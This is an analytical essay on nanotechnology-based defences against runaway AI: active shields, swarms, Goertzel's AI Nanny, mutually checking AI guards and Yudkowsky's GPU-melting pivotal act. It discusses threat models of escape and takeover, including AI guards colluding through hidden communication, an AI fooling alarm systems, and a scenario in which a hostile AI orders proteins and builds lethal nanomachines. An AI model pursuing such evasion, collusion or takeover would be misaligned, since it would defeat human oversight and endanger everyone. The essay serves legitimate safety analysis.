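Mathematical limits also apply to both sides. A random 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for any computer to try, and intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess the right one. But most ciphers depend on an unproven assumption that there is no shortcut. Programmers can get a firmer guarantee by proving that software has certain properties. Peterson and colleagues cite seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of its security and withstood a staged attack that no other software had survived. They also point out that the proof assumes the hardware behaves as specified. An attacker could still target the chip or the person who holds the password.

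The third reason is that a prepared defender can have much greater resources. Even a casual chess player can beat a strong program that starts with only a king and a few pawns. A newly escaped AI might be in a similar position, with little hardware and no factories, in a world full of people who have both. The defender's advantage shrinks with time, and it disappears if the AI helped to design the defences.

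So Kurzweil's rule does not hold in every case, because a wall may stop a mind that could outwit its builders. But the rule is nearly true of the kind of defence he was recommending, because an immune system has to recognise and counter intruders that nobody has seen before. In Freitas's condition, a cleverer intruder lengthens the search time, and the formula sets no limit on how much. Freitas also said that his defenders' advantages assumed "technological equivalence" between the two sides, and a superintelligence is dangerous because it would soon end that equivalence.

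### Who runs the shield

If the shield has to recognise threats and respond in seconds, people cannot make each decision. The proposals differ most in what would make those decisions instead.

The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" in *The Superswarm Option* and imagined a swarm of simple nanomachines throughout the air, oceans and ground, with no central control. Each machine constantly transmits an all-clear signal, which its neighbours monitor. If the signals in an area fade, the surrounding machines attack from every side and multiply as they go, preferably using atoms from the intruders they take apart. Jamming the signals does not help an intruder, because their absence triggers the attack. Scout machines also search for anything unusual, and must report by travelling to meeting points that keep changing.

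Marlow ruled out a central brain because it would slow the response and an enemy could attack it or take it over. Without one, healthy parts of the swarm could attack any part that malfunctioned. The machines would also be too simple to have hostile intentions, and nobody would have to build an infallible artificial mind first.

This is an ingenious alarm, but it is a fixed one. Once an AI knew the rules, it could look for a way to imitate the signal, a problem that Marlow left to encryption and to counting the transmitters in each area. It could also fake an attack and make the swarm multiply for nothing. More fundamentally, the swarm hunts only nanomachines. An AI running in an ordinary data centre would not set it off, and could take as long as it liked to study it. (Nanomachines that attack AI chips are a separate proposal.)

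Marlow acknowledged that the swarm, like Drexler's shield, could not exist before the threat it guards against, so he suggested putting the first nanotechnology laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion bomb that would go off if anything escaped. He also warned that if the swarm itself turned rogue on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". He called the plan insane but thought having no plan was probably more insane, and said he was not proposing that anyone carry it out.

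The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, has separate programmes for nanotechnology and AI, called NanoShield and AIShield. NanoShield is intended to include physical defences. The foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced that it was raising money for the programme, but a spokesman said it would not be paying for orbiting lasers or massive curtains of "utility fog" (clouds of tiny linked robots) in the near future. The fund's goal was to pay for a study by Freitas, who had found early evidence that the chemistry for building diamond structures might be too unreliable at ordinary temperatures for microscopic replicators to threaten humanity, in which case no shield against that kind of gray goo would be needed.

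In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov begin with the motto "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." They accept that people would have only a limited ability to counter a superhuman AI, and conclude that its designers must make it benevolent from the start. Their suggestions include building AI systems that feel empathy and giving them equal rights. The foundation therefore reached the same position as Kurzweil, relying on machines to guard against other machines but on good values to guard against AI.

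The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed putting an AI in charge to prevent or postpone the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI transforms the world. Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, described a system with "mildly superhuman intelligence" and powers of surveillance. In an earlier essay, Goertzel wrote that the delay would give people time to decide what sort of Singularity they wanted. According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the Nanny would be connected to a global surveillance network and control humanity's robots, with built-in inhibitions against modifying itself. GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* adds that the Nanny would reinterpret its goals when people asked it to, and hand over control to another AI at a set time.

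The Nanny has a great advantage over the other shields: it would never have to fight a superintelligence, because it would stop anyone from building one. If it acted early enough, it would only have to be cleverer than human programmers and their existing AI systems. It would then matter much less that, as Kurzweil points out, no more advanced technology exists to defend against AI.

But the Nanny would have more than human intelligence and control the world's robots, so its builders would have to be sure of its aims. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then researchers at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that making it safe would mean solving most or all of the problems of making a friendly AI. For example, the Nanny is supposed to prevent any technology that would hinder it, but also to accept correction from people. A tool for correcting the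 Nanny could easily look like a technology that hinders it, and the Nanny would have to tell the two apart.

The guard's dilemma is that a runaway AI can outwit a simple guard such as Marlow's swarm, while an intelligent guard may keep up, but only if its builders have already aligned it, and people who could do that reliably would have much less need of a guard. *First human upload as AI Nanny* objects that Goertzel's Nanny is "still superintelligent and not easy to control", and proposes a middle option, a simpler guard based on an upload (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain). An upload might well have more familiar motives, but it would also be one person with the power to watch and control every place on Earth, and human motives have not made that kind of power safe in the past.

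Peterson and colleagues try to avoid the dilemma by using many guards, none of which has to be fully trustworthy. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made up of people, machines and institutions with different aims, and that it has coped with powerful members such as companies and states because none could dominate the rest. They propose that many parties deploy advanced AI systems at the same time, so that the systems keep one another in check. They reason that people who know enough to give one all-powerful AI the right goal should also know enough to prevent any one AI from taking over.

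This requires less of each guard than the Nanny does, and it is probably the best of these answers. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because companies and states are made of people, who work at human speed and can refuse orders or talk to journalists. AI systems may do none of these things, and if they are copies of one model, they may all fail in the same way.

The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* explains that guards can notice when one of them uses force, but not so easily when it secretly passes on information, which is mostly what conspiring AI guards would do. The guards also depend on sensors, some of which may belong to the attacker and give false readings. A conspiracy among a few guards might still fail if the rest remained loyal, so the builders would have to align enough guards to defeat the conspirators, but not every guard.

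## Nanomachines that would destroy AI chips

Goertzel's Nanny would stop people from building a superintelligence by watching and governing them. Yudkowsky has described a blunter method, in which nanomachines would find and melt the world's GPUs. The machines would destroy the hardware before anyone could train a dangerous AI on it, so they would not have to fight one.

### Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act

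In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of alignment in a series of online chats with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups would have an AI that could destroy the world if they scaled it up. One of those groups would have to use its AI to stop everyone else from building another, which he calls a pivotal act. In his example, the AI designs "self-replicating open-air nanosystems", and the group uses them only to melt all GPUs.

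*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* says the term "pivotal act" caught on quickly after the chats came out, and asks people not to stretch its meaning. A pivotal act has to make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer would not count, and neither would proving the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof would not make alignment any easier. Even destroying every chip factory would be borderline, because people could rebuild the factories within a generation or improve their algorithms until the old chips were good enough.

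Yudkowsky does not advocate melting the world's GPUs. He believes that every act large enough to work is far from politically acceptable, and he has a different one in mind that he declines to name. The GPU example lets him discuss the scale of the problem while telling anyone outraged by it that he has no plan to do it. In 2022 he called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He also considers it needlessly hard to align, because the machines would have to work in the open, among countless things they must not damage.

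This makes the example hard to assess. Its defenders can answer any objection by saying that nobody is proposing it, and Yudkowsky has not described the act he prefers, so nobody can test that either. But he uses the GPU example to indicate how much power is needed, so it is fair to ask what the swarm would involve.

### Why he thinks nothing smaller would work

GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the largest companies all held back, smaller ones would reach that capability later with less computing power. An AI too weak to be dangerous would not stop them. Yudkowsky compared it to a sponge, which is safe but does not prevent anyone from building something worse.

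He concluded that there are no weak pivotal acts. People could probably already carry out any plan simple enough for a harmless AI to devise and execute, and they have not. A plan beyond people's abilities would have to come from an AI that can do things they cannot foresee, and such an AI is dangerous unless it is aligned.

Ngo raised several gentler uses of AI, and Yudkowsky rejected each of them:

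| Use of AI | Yudkowsky's reply |
| --- | --- |
| Speeding up alignment research | The AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology, which is more dangerous than designing nanomachines |
| Proving mathematical theorems | This would be much safer, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world |
| Monitoring AI projects so closely that the United States and China could work together | Governments would refuse, or would agree only to something too weak; if it is possible, AI is hardly needed |
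| Producing evidence that frightens leaders into slowing AI down | This means superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst skill to try to align |

The last two replies are the weakest. They assume that what governments will accept stays much the same, but a bad accident can change that in weeks. A company that has built something alarming can also frighten outsiders just by showing it to them, without any superhuman persuasion.

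One critic, responding to *Pivotal Acts means something specific*, objects that the concept draws an artificial line between possible actions and pushes people towards heroic ones, which are rarely how complex systems become safer. Airlines became safe through thousands of small changes, none of which would have passed a test like Yudkowsky's. His argument may well show that no single weak act is enough, but it does much less to show that twenty of them together would fail. But airlines had decades of crashes to learn from, and Yudkowsky's main worry is that the first serious failure of a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

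### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

If designing the nanomachines requires a superintelligence, Yudkowsky would want one that knows as little as possible about anything else. He told Ngo that having an AI design nanomachines was lethally dangerous, but less so than having it write AI code or model people in detail.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, without pursuing wider goals. Ngo asked how designing nanotechnology differs from that. Yudkowsky conceded that if the two problems were of the same kind, people could perhaps "just safely go do that" with AlphaFold's successor, but he doubted that they were. He expected that, just as an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, an AI trained to solve very hard engineering problems would gain general skills that also work on people. Ngo wondered whether training could keep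 an AI's attention almost entirely on the engineering, with perhaps one percent left for manipulating its operators. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanomachines and spends one percent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal.

In a later comment he described the safest version he could think of, although he still did not expect it to work. The AI would think about nanotechnology and one application of it, and never about AI design, its programmers or any other mind. If it began to think about any of these, an alarm would go off and the operators would have to abandon the whole line of research. If they just interrupted the thought and carried on, the twentieth such thought might escape the alarm. He preferred this to a group of AI systems that watch one another, as Peterson and colleagues propose, because those systems would have to think about minds and deception all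 the time.

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes the same type of system, an AI that is excellent with materials and machines but cannot model minds beyond a short approved list. According to the entry, this restriction could make the AI significantly easier to build safely, but its builders would still have to solve most of the other problems, including how to make it accept correction.

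An AI like this would be badly suited to melting the world's GPUs. Owners would hide their chips, disguise them and fight back, and the AI could not plan for this because it cannot think about people. Yudkowsky pairs his narrow AI with a simpler task, which he won't name.

### What the swarm would have to do

The machines would first have to spread, which Freitas estimates would take about a month. To leave the chips' owners no time to react, the machines would have to do no damage until they had finished spreading and then destroy the chips all at once, as in Kurzweil's two-stage attack. They would also have to get into sealed rooms and underground sites.

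Melting a chip is comparatively easy. A large GPU contains roughly 1.5 grams of silicon. Heating that from room temperature and melting it takes a little over four kilojoules, about as much energy as the chip uses in six seconds under heavy load. Machines that cut a few of its wires would need far less energy.

Recognising the right chips is much harder. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and engineers have sometimes made large groups of them competitive with GPUs. Sparing these processors may only slow AI development, but destroying them would take away the computers that run hospitals, banks and food supplies. The swarm's designers would have to choose a point between these extremes, and the more protection from AI they chose, the more they would damage the economy.

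They could define the target by speed instead of type, such as any device that performs more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of a leading GPU from 2022. But developers can divide a job among many slower machines, as volunteer projects have done with home computers for decades. Some estimates also put the human brain at about that speed, so the rule might need an exception for people.

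Yudkowsky defines the target more carefully. In one version, the machines destroy GPU farms and prevent anyone from connecting more than one GPU to another. In another, they destroy clusters of more than four. Either version would let people keep GPUs for games and medical scanners, but the machines would have to work out how computers are connected, which is harder to detect than a chip. A spare GPU in a warehouse belongs to no cluster and gives off no heat, so the machines would have to leave it alone and keep monitoring it.

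Chip designers could also study which devices the machines attack, work out which features trigger an attack, and design an AI chip without them. The AI in charge of the swarm probably needs powerful chips too, so the machines would have to recognise and spare those. Anyone who learned how the machines recognised them could try to give other chips the same identifying features.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, had a much easier version of this task. Its makers knew which machines they were attacking and what software controlled them, yet it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges. Nanomachines that can inspect a chip directly should do better than a worm that has to get in through software. But destroying a tenth of the centrifuges was enough to set Iran back, while nanomachines would have to destroy more than 90% of the world's GPUs to leave too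 few to train a dangerous AI.

The machines would also have to copy themselves across the entire surface of the Earth without harming people, other living things or vital equipment. Their instructions would have to rule out dangerous shortcuts. People make GPUs, so the surest way to keep the number of GPUs at zero is to kill everyone, and an AI that pursued the goal literally might do that.

Finally, the swarm would have to keep finding and destroying new chips until someone decided what should happen next, because the effect of a single strike would last only until people rebuilt. Yudkowsky's reply to the problem of redesigned chips was that the group might need further moves but would by then be able to make them. This is probably true of a group with an obedient superintelligence. But the same reply would answer every objection of this kind, and it makes the nanomachines almost incidental,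 since success would depend mainly on the AI's obedience and skill.

### Governments, rivals and intentions

A group that destroyed the world's most valuable computers would make an enemy of every major government. Police could arrest the team, or an army could bomb the servers or seize the AI for its own purposes. They could also act well before the strike, because a project that needs novel factories and billions of dollars of equipment is hard to hide.

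Yudkowsky counts surviving this reaction as part of the task. He admitted in 2021 that he could not see how a group would get into a position to act, even if it had solved alignment. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to imagine anyone safely aligning the AI. Critics pointed out that larger countries would put great pressure on a small state to hand over the AI and its team. Defenders answered that few countries would threaten a state whose ally could find and melt any object it chose. One of them suggested moving the team and the AI to the Moon first, and thought it plausible that the world would give in for ten years or so after such a display of force. But a nuclear power that had just lost its most advanced computers might assume that its weapons were next and use them while it could.

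The AI researcher Andrew Critch is more concerned about the years before the strike. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), he argues that a company does harm merely by planning to shut down all other AI projects by force. Other companies would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and safety, and race harder to build powerful AI first. The company planning the shutdown would have to hire people willing to break into other people's buildings and computers for the greater good, and its managers would have to wonder whether those people might do the same to them. Once the company had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could intervene.

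John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that these difficulties might still be easier to overcome than getting all the major governments to act together effectively. Critch answered, also in the comments on *Pivotal Act Intentions*, that an act cannot "come out of a vacuum" and that this comparison leaves out the trouble the intention causes long before the act. Critch's argument is stronger in one respect, because the harm from planning begins at once and is fairly likely, whereas the benefit arrives only if the group wins the race, aligns its AI and survives the consequences. But Wentworth's question is still a good one, since Critch does not show that governments would act in time.

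Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to use it. In a second essay, he suggested that many states and companies could each build part of a worldwide network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He explained that he had chosen to say "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these things are.

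He is right that a shared network would also involve force, and vagueness can hide that. But it matters who uses the force. Institutions that build a network piece by piece can argue about it, test it in one country and correct it, without having to take the world by surprise.

### The people who would rebuild the chips

By 2025 some critics were arguing that the example pays too much attention to hardware and too little to people and power. If the nanomachines keep destroying GPUs and nobody has persuaded the public that this is necessary, people will try to build new GPUs and resist whoever stops them. The group would have to suppress that resistance for as long as it wanted the ban to last. These critics see the suppression as the actual pivotal act, because an AI able to keep all of humanity under control would have many ways besides melting chips to prevent people from building a rival.

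This objection is strong against a permanent swarm but weaker against a temporary one. Yudkowsky's defenders want to buy time, after which humanity could argue for a century about whether the act was justified. They have not explained how anyone would make a group that had just overpowered every government give that power back.

The alternative proposed in 2025 was an aligned superintelligence that demonstrates what it could do, harms nobody, explains the danger and then switches itself off. People could then choose whether to regulate AI. This is far less oppressive, but people could watch the demonstration and build another superintelligence anyway. Also, an AI tasked with changing the minds of everyone on Earth would be using the skill that Yudkowsky most wanted to avoid.

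### A check that needs an obedient AI first

All these versions, including the gentle one, begin with a powerful AI that does what its operators want, so using the swarm as a check on runaway AI is close to circular. The swarm could protect the world from other people's AI, but not from the AI that builds it, which would be among the most dangerous in existence. Yudkowsky acknowledges this danger. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its operators actively keep it safe, and stresses that they would have to succeed at the first attempt.

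The plan is not entirely circular, because aligning an AI for one task may be much easier than aligning it for every task. Yudkowsky sets a low bar, saying he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His defenders think that an AI able to melt the GPUs and supply a Moon base would be far easier to align than one that could safely do anything people asked. If so, limited progress on alignment could give people time to make more. Critics doubt that the difference is so large, since the AI would have to do original science, withstand the world's armies and leave everyone unharmed. They also argue that a group that could manage all that safely might be able to build a lasting defence against dangerous AI instead.

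The swarm would also have to arrive before an escaped AI had nanotechnology of its own. The AI would be vulnerable to the swarm while it still depended on GPUs. With nanotechnology, it could build other kinds of computer, such as Drexler's block of sapphire, and would no longer need GPUs.

### The same machines as a weapon

Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology as his standard example of how a hostile AI would win. In his 2022 version, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines resembling bacteria but made of diamond-like material. They run on sunlight and air, spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and thinks a real one might find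 something better.

The hostile swarm would need nearly the same technology as the protective one but would be much easier to build. Both would have to copy themselves, spread across the planet and act on a signal, but the protective swarm would also have to tell one chip from another, keep up with new designs and leave eight billion people unharmed. An AI that could build the safeguard could therefore build the weapon sooner, and a small error in its aims might be enough to turn the safeguard into the weapon.

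The swarm defence also depends more than the threat does on nanotechnology being possible and on an AI being able to develop it quickly. If nanotechnology turns out to be slow to develop or unworkable, a hostile AI can look for another weapon, but people who were counting on the swarm would have no defence ready.

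## Whether nanotechnology could arrive before advanced AI

Active shields and chip-melting swarms have to be working before the AI they target exists. Whether that order is likely depends on how far nanotechnology has come and how fast AI is advancing. The people who first debated the matter began by asking instead whether the world would be safer if nanotechnology came first, and several of the most influential decided that it would not.

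### The argument on the Extropians list

Much of the early debate took place on the Extropians mailing list, an online forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. In August 1997 one member, Anders Sandberg, wrote that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several active shields and make them slightly different from everyone else's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?* (1997), asked whether anybody knew of any work on whether such shields were feasible. (Freitas's calculations came three years later.)

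Drexler told Bostrom that a world with both nanotechnology and intelligent life could be stable. Bostrom was inclined to agree, but he worried that the only way to get there might be to "tunnel" through an impossible region, as a quantum particle can pass a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. Civilisations can't do that, so a world with shields may be safe but unreachable if every route to it passes through a period when nanotechnological weapons exist without shields against them.

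In January 2001 Marlow, who later designed the superswarm, argued on the list for developing nanotechnology and against developing AI. He thought nanotechnology was by far the biggest risk he could see, but that it offered nearly limitless advantages, while a machine brighter than people offered "only certain disaster". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Active shields* (2001) that people face both risks if nanotechnology comes first, because a successful shield "can't build a Friendly AI", but only one if AI comes first, because a friendly AI can help them deal with nanotechnology.

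The remark about shields is true, but a shield could still be useful by stopping everyone from building an unfriendly AI while researchers worked out how to build a friendly one. Counting risks also ignores their size, and two small risks may be better than one large one. Yudkowsky did address size two days later, in *Re: Paradox* (2001), where he called AI much less risky than nanotechnology. He thought he knew how to build a friendly AI, but he could see no way of developing nanotechnology that didn't end in a short war.

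Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the same argument more carefully. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so waiting does not avoid that risk. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce the danger of people using nanotechnology for war or terrorism. Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but these two goals conflict because taking care slows development.

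### Molecular computers and careless AI

Yudkowsky's second argument was that nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous. In *Re: Paradox* he predicted computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, on which anyone could create an AI by brute force, without knowledge or wisdom. By 2008 he had turned this into a general test of whether success with each technology would help with the other. He concluded that friendly AI would help a great deal with nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would supply computing power but do nothing to make an AI friendlier. More computing power lowers the skill needed to build an AI, so people who understand less of what they are doing could build one.

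The AI researcher Steve Omohundro also expected molecular computers to make brute-force methods practical. In a talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said that whichever came first, nanotechnology or advanced AI, would probably lead quickly to the other.

Much of this has happened without nanotechnology. Developers now build AI by training very large networks on vast amounts of conventional hardware, and they understand little of what the networks learn. A commenter on *Total Nano Domination*, a blog post about runaway technical progress, objected that ordinary processors would keep improving with or without molecular manufacturing. The objection was a good one, so some of the harm Yudkowsky feared from nanocomputers is no longer a reason to avoid them.

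Computers could still become far more energy-efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler estimated that atomically precise manufacturing could cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by a factor of roughly a million, an estimate he considered conservative. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts today would then need 100 watts for the same computing, about as much as an incandescent light bulb.

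Bostrom returned to the question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes two kinds of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) explains that a state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and waiting does not by itself increase it. If people will create superintelligence anyway, they should do so when they are best prepared, as long as the state risks in the meantime are small.

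Bostrom still thought that AI should come before nanotechnology. Umbrello and Baum (2018) report two of his reasons in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*: AI could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, and faster computers built with nanotechnology could shorten the "takeoff" from a modest AI to a superintelligence, leaving people less time to train it to behave well. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he said that faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase the risk to human survival. He listed better AI hardware among the dangers, but he worried more about nanotechnology arms races and deliberate gray goo.

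### The case for nanotechnology first

Umbrello and Baum object that Bostrom's first reason assumes nanotechnology would do more harm than good without an AI to manage it. They tentatively find that it would do more good than harm. Cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change, and better conventional weapons might let countries give up nuclear ones. They warn that this finding depends on the size of other risks, including AI, that nobody has measured well.

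They also describe the most direct way early nanotechnology could make AI safer. Checking that AI projects are taking precautions requires finding the projects first, and nanotechnology could provide small, cheap sensors in enormous numbers. If people could use these sensors to watch for dangerous projects, they might not need a swarm to fight them.

Material abundance might help too. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing could remove some of the pressures over resources, climate and development that people expect to cause conflict this century. Governments with less to fight over might be less inclined to race each other to build AI. If nanotechnology made it possible to enhance human intelligence or upload human brains, more capable researchers could work on alignment. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that enhancing human intelligence would make friendly AI easier, but he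 doubted that it would happen in time.

The surveillance argument has a serious problem, because nanotechnology would improve the sensors but also make AI projects much harder to find. Inspectors can find large projects today because they need huge buildings, thousands of chips and their own power supplies. If the same work ran on 100 watts, about as much as a light bulb uses, it could be done in a cupboard. Umbrello and Baum, who also worry about privacy and abuse, judge that nanotechnology's net effect on AI risk would probably be harmful.

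The defenders' best reply is to let nanofactories make the sensors but not the computers. Drexler has extended his idea of limited assemblers to "restricted" nanofactories, which could be designed not to make powerful processors. But the restriction would have to apply to every nanofactory in the world, including those that governments develop in secret, and Drexler says existing policy offers no effective way to stop a country from developing its own.

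### How much safer AI would have to become

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and AI a 20 percent risk, and that a safe AI would remove the nanotechnology risk entirely. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 80 percent. If nanotechnology comes first and AI stays just as dangerous, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent.

Developing nanotechnology first is the better order only if it makes AI safer. If *r* is the new AI risk, then 0.9 × (1 − *r*) must exceed 0.8, so *r* must be below about 11 percent. The shields, sensors and extra time would together have to remove almost half of the AI risk to break even. If molecular computers instead raised the AI risk to 30 percent, the chance of surviving both technologies would fall to 63 percent.

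The answer changes a great deal with the starting figures:

| Nanotechnology risk | AI risk if AI comes first | Nanotechnology risk left after a safe AI | Nanotechnology first is better if it cuts AI risk below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| 2% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 0% | No cut is enough |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 44% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 89% |

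Surprisingly, the bottom two rows show that the more dangerous AI is, the smaller the improvement that would justify facing nanotechnology first. At an AI risk of 20 percent, nanotechnology has to remove 44 percent of that risk. At 90 percent, it has to remove only slightly more than one percent, because the chance of surviving AI is so small that very little is lost by risking it on nanotechnology.

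In 2001, Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more dangerous than AI, and on that assumption no shield could justify developing it first. He has since become far more pessimistic about AI, so his old way of counting risks no longer settles which should come first. The case against developing nanotechnology first now rests almost entirely on the claim that molecular computers would make AI more dangerous.

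The arithmetic also depends on both technologies arriving whatever anyone does. If a shield could enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence, the AI risk would drop to zero, and the total risk would be 10 percent with nanotechnology first, compared with 20 percent with superintelligence first. Bostrom excluded this possibility in 2003 by assuming that someone will eventually build superintelligence.

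Another assumption is that the 10 percent is a step risk, which the world faces once. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. At that rate, nanotechnology would have to delay AI by about nine years to lower the risk from 20 percent to 11. Natural disasters would hardly matter over nine years, since McAleese puts their risk to human survival at about 0.0001 percent a year. But nanotechnology weapons might be a state risk, which builds up over time. If they added one percent a year, they would cancel the yearly benefit of alignment research, and only a shield that worked well against other people's nanotechnology could prevent that.

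### Where molecular nanotechnology stands

All of this assumes that someone can build the machines. Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley raised two objections to assemblers that pick up atoms and put them in place. The assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so too few of them would fit around the reaction, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which position reactive molecules without them. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water and can't make most of the materials Drexler wanted.

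Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different machines. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that Smalley had attacked an assembler that could make anything, which Drexler had not claimed was possible, although he admitted using "universal assembler" in a section heading. Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed for its review suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

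Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, for an official opinion, and the council gave one in four pages of a 2006 report. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think them a reliable basis for prediction. They could not say what range of reactions, error rates, speeds or efficiencies such systems would eventually reach, and they recommended funding experiments to find out. A report by Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, though Open Philanthropy notes that it seemed to address small mobile assemblers rather than factories.

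Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus. Most of its interviewees thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. He favoured the "hard" route, which uses the fine tip of a scanning probe microscope to place atoms one by one. Drexler and Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, preferred the "soft" route through proteins and DNA. Drexler wanted soft machines to lead to hard ones, but Jones doubted that soft machines could ever build them.

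In 2023 a writer using the name titotal returned to the hard route in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique of the diamond-like killer machines in Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers have made real progress on that route since 1989, when a team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms only rested on the surface, whereas the 18 carbon atoms that Cowie and colleagues placed are chemically bonded to it. The tip released the carbon, which is some evidence against Smalley's second objection, at least for one reaction on one very cold surface.

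But 18 atoms is far fewer than the roughly 70 million that Freitas's smallest all-consuming replicator would need. Placing that many at two atoms a minute, without a break, would take about 67 years, and an error rate of one atom in a million would leave about 70 mistakes. Drexler assumes that his nanofactory would have devices that each perform a million operations a second, in arrays large enough to build another factory a metre across in about 1,000 seconds.

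On the soft route, researchers can already make DNA strands fold into planned three-dimensional shapes, and they have built DNA machines with moving arms. But these structures are too floppy to hold a small molecule exactly where a reaction needs it. Drexler has proposed an intermediate machine, like a molecular 3D printer, that works in liquid and adds building blocks with a precision of about a nanometre, or several atoms' width. Even this machine would be a tool for making better tools, well short of an assembler.

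Protein design has advanced fastest, and AI is the main reason. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and newer systems do the reverse, proposing a sequence that should fold into the shape a designer wants. David Baker, an American biochemist, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Some designed proteins bind to a chosen target, and others speed up a chosen reaction. But each does a fixed job, whereas an assembler would have to follow changing instructions, as a ribosome does.

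### Whether AI could shorten the road

Yudkowsky has long thought that a superintelligence could finish developing nanotechnology very quickly. In 2008 he described an earlier version of his mail-order protein scenario, in which an AI thinks a million times faster than people and can already predict how proteins fold. He guessed that it would have a first crude nanomachine in about a week. Laboratory work and deliveries would take up most of that week, which the AI would experience as more than 19,000 years.

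His critics answer that the slow part is running experiments and building equipment, not thinking. The published research on molecules comes from many laboratories with different equipment, and it leaves gaps. A superintelligence could work out every theory consistent with the results, but it would still need new experiments to learn which theory is true. It would also need specialised tools that don't exist yet, and a great deal of labour, probably by robots, to build and run them. The critics have support from the National Research Council's reviewers, who said that nobody could reliably calculate error rates or reaction speeds.

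The disagreement is about how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence. If one week-long round is enough, Yudkowsky's estimate stands. If the work takes 200 such rounds, each depending on the results of the last, it takes almost four years however fast the AI thinks. An AI could reduce the number of rounds by running many experiments at once and choosing the most informative ones. Better tools could also shorten each round. Drexler expects his molecular printer to let researchers test a new design almost as soon as they have made it.

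Recent evidence slightly supports the critics. AI systems such as AlphaFold have predicted the shapes of most proteins well since 2020, but nobody has built an assembler. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a general superintelligence in mind, but it suggests that protein folding was only one obstacle among many.

In the 2015 conversation, Drexler said that soft nanotechnology is difficult to design but relatively simple to make, while hard nanotechnology is simple to design, but nobody can yet make the parts. This suggests that AI would help most with soft nanotechnology, because it is already very good at that kind of design problem. AI can also help with hard nanotechnology by planning experiments and running laboratories, but someone still has to build each generation of tools with the one before.

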